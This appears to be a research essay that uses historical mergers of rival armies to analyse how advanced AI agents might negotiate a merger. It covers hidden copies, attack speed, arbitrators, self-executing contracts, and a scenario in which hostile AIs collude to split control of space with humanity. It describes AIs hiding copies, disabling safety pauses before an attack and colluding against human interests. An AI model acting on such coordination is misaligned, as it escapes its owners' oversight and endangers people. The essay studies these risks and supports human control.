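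Human control makes merging harder. Dai argued in 2019 that an AI whose owners can shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI that lacks this feature or has it in a different form. Part of the merged agent would obey a separate chain of command outside the merger, rather like the CNDP officers whose network looked to Rwanda. This may be a good reason for people to keep the off switch.

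### Copies and speed

An AI agent can hand over one copy of itself and keep another, whereas a battalion that joins a new army leaves its old one. The agent's partner would have to prove that no hidden copy exists, which is harder than finding the heavy weapons that the CNDP hid from Congo's army. But a hidden copy can do little without computing power, so inspectors would do better to count chips and measure electricity use than to search for files.

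Copies may also be more loyal than soldiers, many of whom abandoned their leaders in Congo and Syria. Copies of one agent would presumably share its goal and respond to the same signal in the same way. The agent would then have fewer internal rivals to guard against, and a merger would be easier to negotiate. But an intact subsystem would also be more dangerous if its owner decided to fight.

Because AI agents act quickly, they could exchange small amounts of control thousands of times a day, which favours a gradual handover. But they could also attack within seconds. Hammond and colleagues point to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Later research found that automated traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Agents that mistook an accident for an attack might have even less time to discover the mistake than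 the bodyguards in Juba did, and human mediators would be too slow to help.

The physical part of a merger would still be slow. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs reach their deal quickly but then have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power while factories make the new chips. If an attack takes seconds and transferring hardware takes months, the defection window is very long by the agents' standards. Automatic pauses, like the one that halted trading in 2010, could give the agents time to check whether an alarm is false, though an agent planning an attack would want to disable the pauses first.

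### Who could guarantee the merger

Most AI agents today run on machines owned by companies and governments, which could guarantee a merger because they can switch the machines off. Owners therefore have more control over the agents than peacekeepers have had over armies. Guaranteeing a merger becomes harder if the agents belong to rival owners or grow too powerful for any owner to control. In 2008 Dai imagined self-modifying minds combining with the help of a trusted third party, and asked who would play that role once only two groups were left.

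Leskelä suggests that several AIs could build an arbitrator with no goals of its own and far more computing power than any of them. It would only verify promises, so the agents might accept it more readily than they would a ruler. Because they would all watch its construction, none could easily bias it. But it would be expensive, it would have to keep growing as the agents did, and even a much more capable system might not understand their networks. If only two agents built it, the weaker one might be unable to detect what the stronger one had hidden.

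Contracts could help less powerful agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes commitment devices, including contracts that software carries out automatically. Agents could use these devices to promise to avoid a risk as long as others do too, although users might find ways around them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language-model agents that negotiate and carry out their own contracts, which range from formal rules to ordinary language. Such contracts are useful when someone can enforce them or when there is little to gain from breaking them. They would offer little protection against a partner that could take over the machine the contract runs on.

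A joint successor could also provide some of the missing guarantee. Its builders could program it to act exactly as A would if B failed to transfer its resources, and exactly as B would if A failed. Neither would then lose by transferring first. No army could offer this arrangement, but it works only if both builders can verify the program before they transfer anything.

### Peace for the agents and for everyone else

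People in Yemen or Bosnia had good reason to want their armies not to fight, but people outside an AI merger may have more to fear if it succeeds than if it fails. In the 2026 scenario, two of the three AIs that make the deal have goals hostile to human interests, and the settlement gives them three-quarters of space and humanity the rest. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AIs collusion and treat it, like conflict, as a danger. A government that learned of an unfinished merger between two dangerous AIs might want to keep it unfinished or stop it altogether, if it could do so without provoking a war between them.

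### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could fairly object that we can learn very little about AI agents from human armies. Armies stayed apart partly because officers wanted to protect their incomes and minorities feared massacre, and AI agents may have no comparable motives. Clifton allows that AIs might acquire humanlike bargaining habits from the way people train them, but nobody knows how strong those habits would be in an agent capable of merging.

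The evidence is also weak for armies themselves. Krebs and Licklider doubt that mergers do much to cause peace, so a prediction about AI based on such cases would depend on both a doubtful analogy and a doubtful causal claim. The general logic also doesn't depend on evidence from armies. Clifton, for example, applied Fearon's and Powell's theories to AI without discussing Yemen. Even for more familiar comparisons, such as nuclear deterrence and ransomware, Clifton writes that it is unclear how much we could learn about interactions between advanced AIs from case studies of threats.

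The objection about motives is a strong reason not to apply the cases' findings about officers and ethnic groups to AI agents. It is a weaker objection to the example of the handover date, which requires only that each agent wants something, distrusts the other and cannot recover what it gives up. But the example would not apply to an agent that could verify its partner's goal, which no army has ever been able to do.

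The cases add mostly practical lessons to the theory. In Angola and Syria, formal declarations and troop numbers were poor guides to whom soldiers would obey. Anyone monitoring a merger of AI agents should therefore give little weight to a declared common goal and try to find out which machines each agent could still use against the other. The cases are probably most relevant while people still own those machines and decide when to hand them over, because the owners would have much the same fears as the leaders in Sana'a and Aden.
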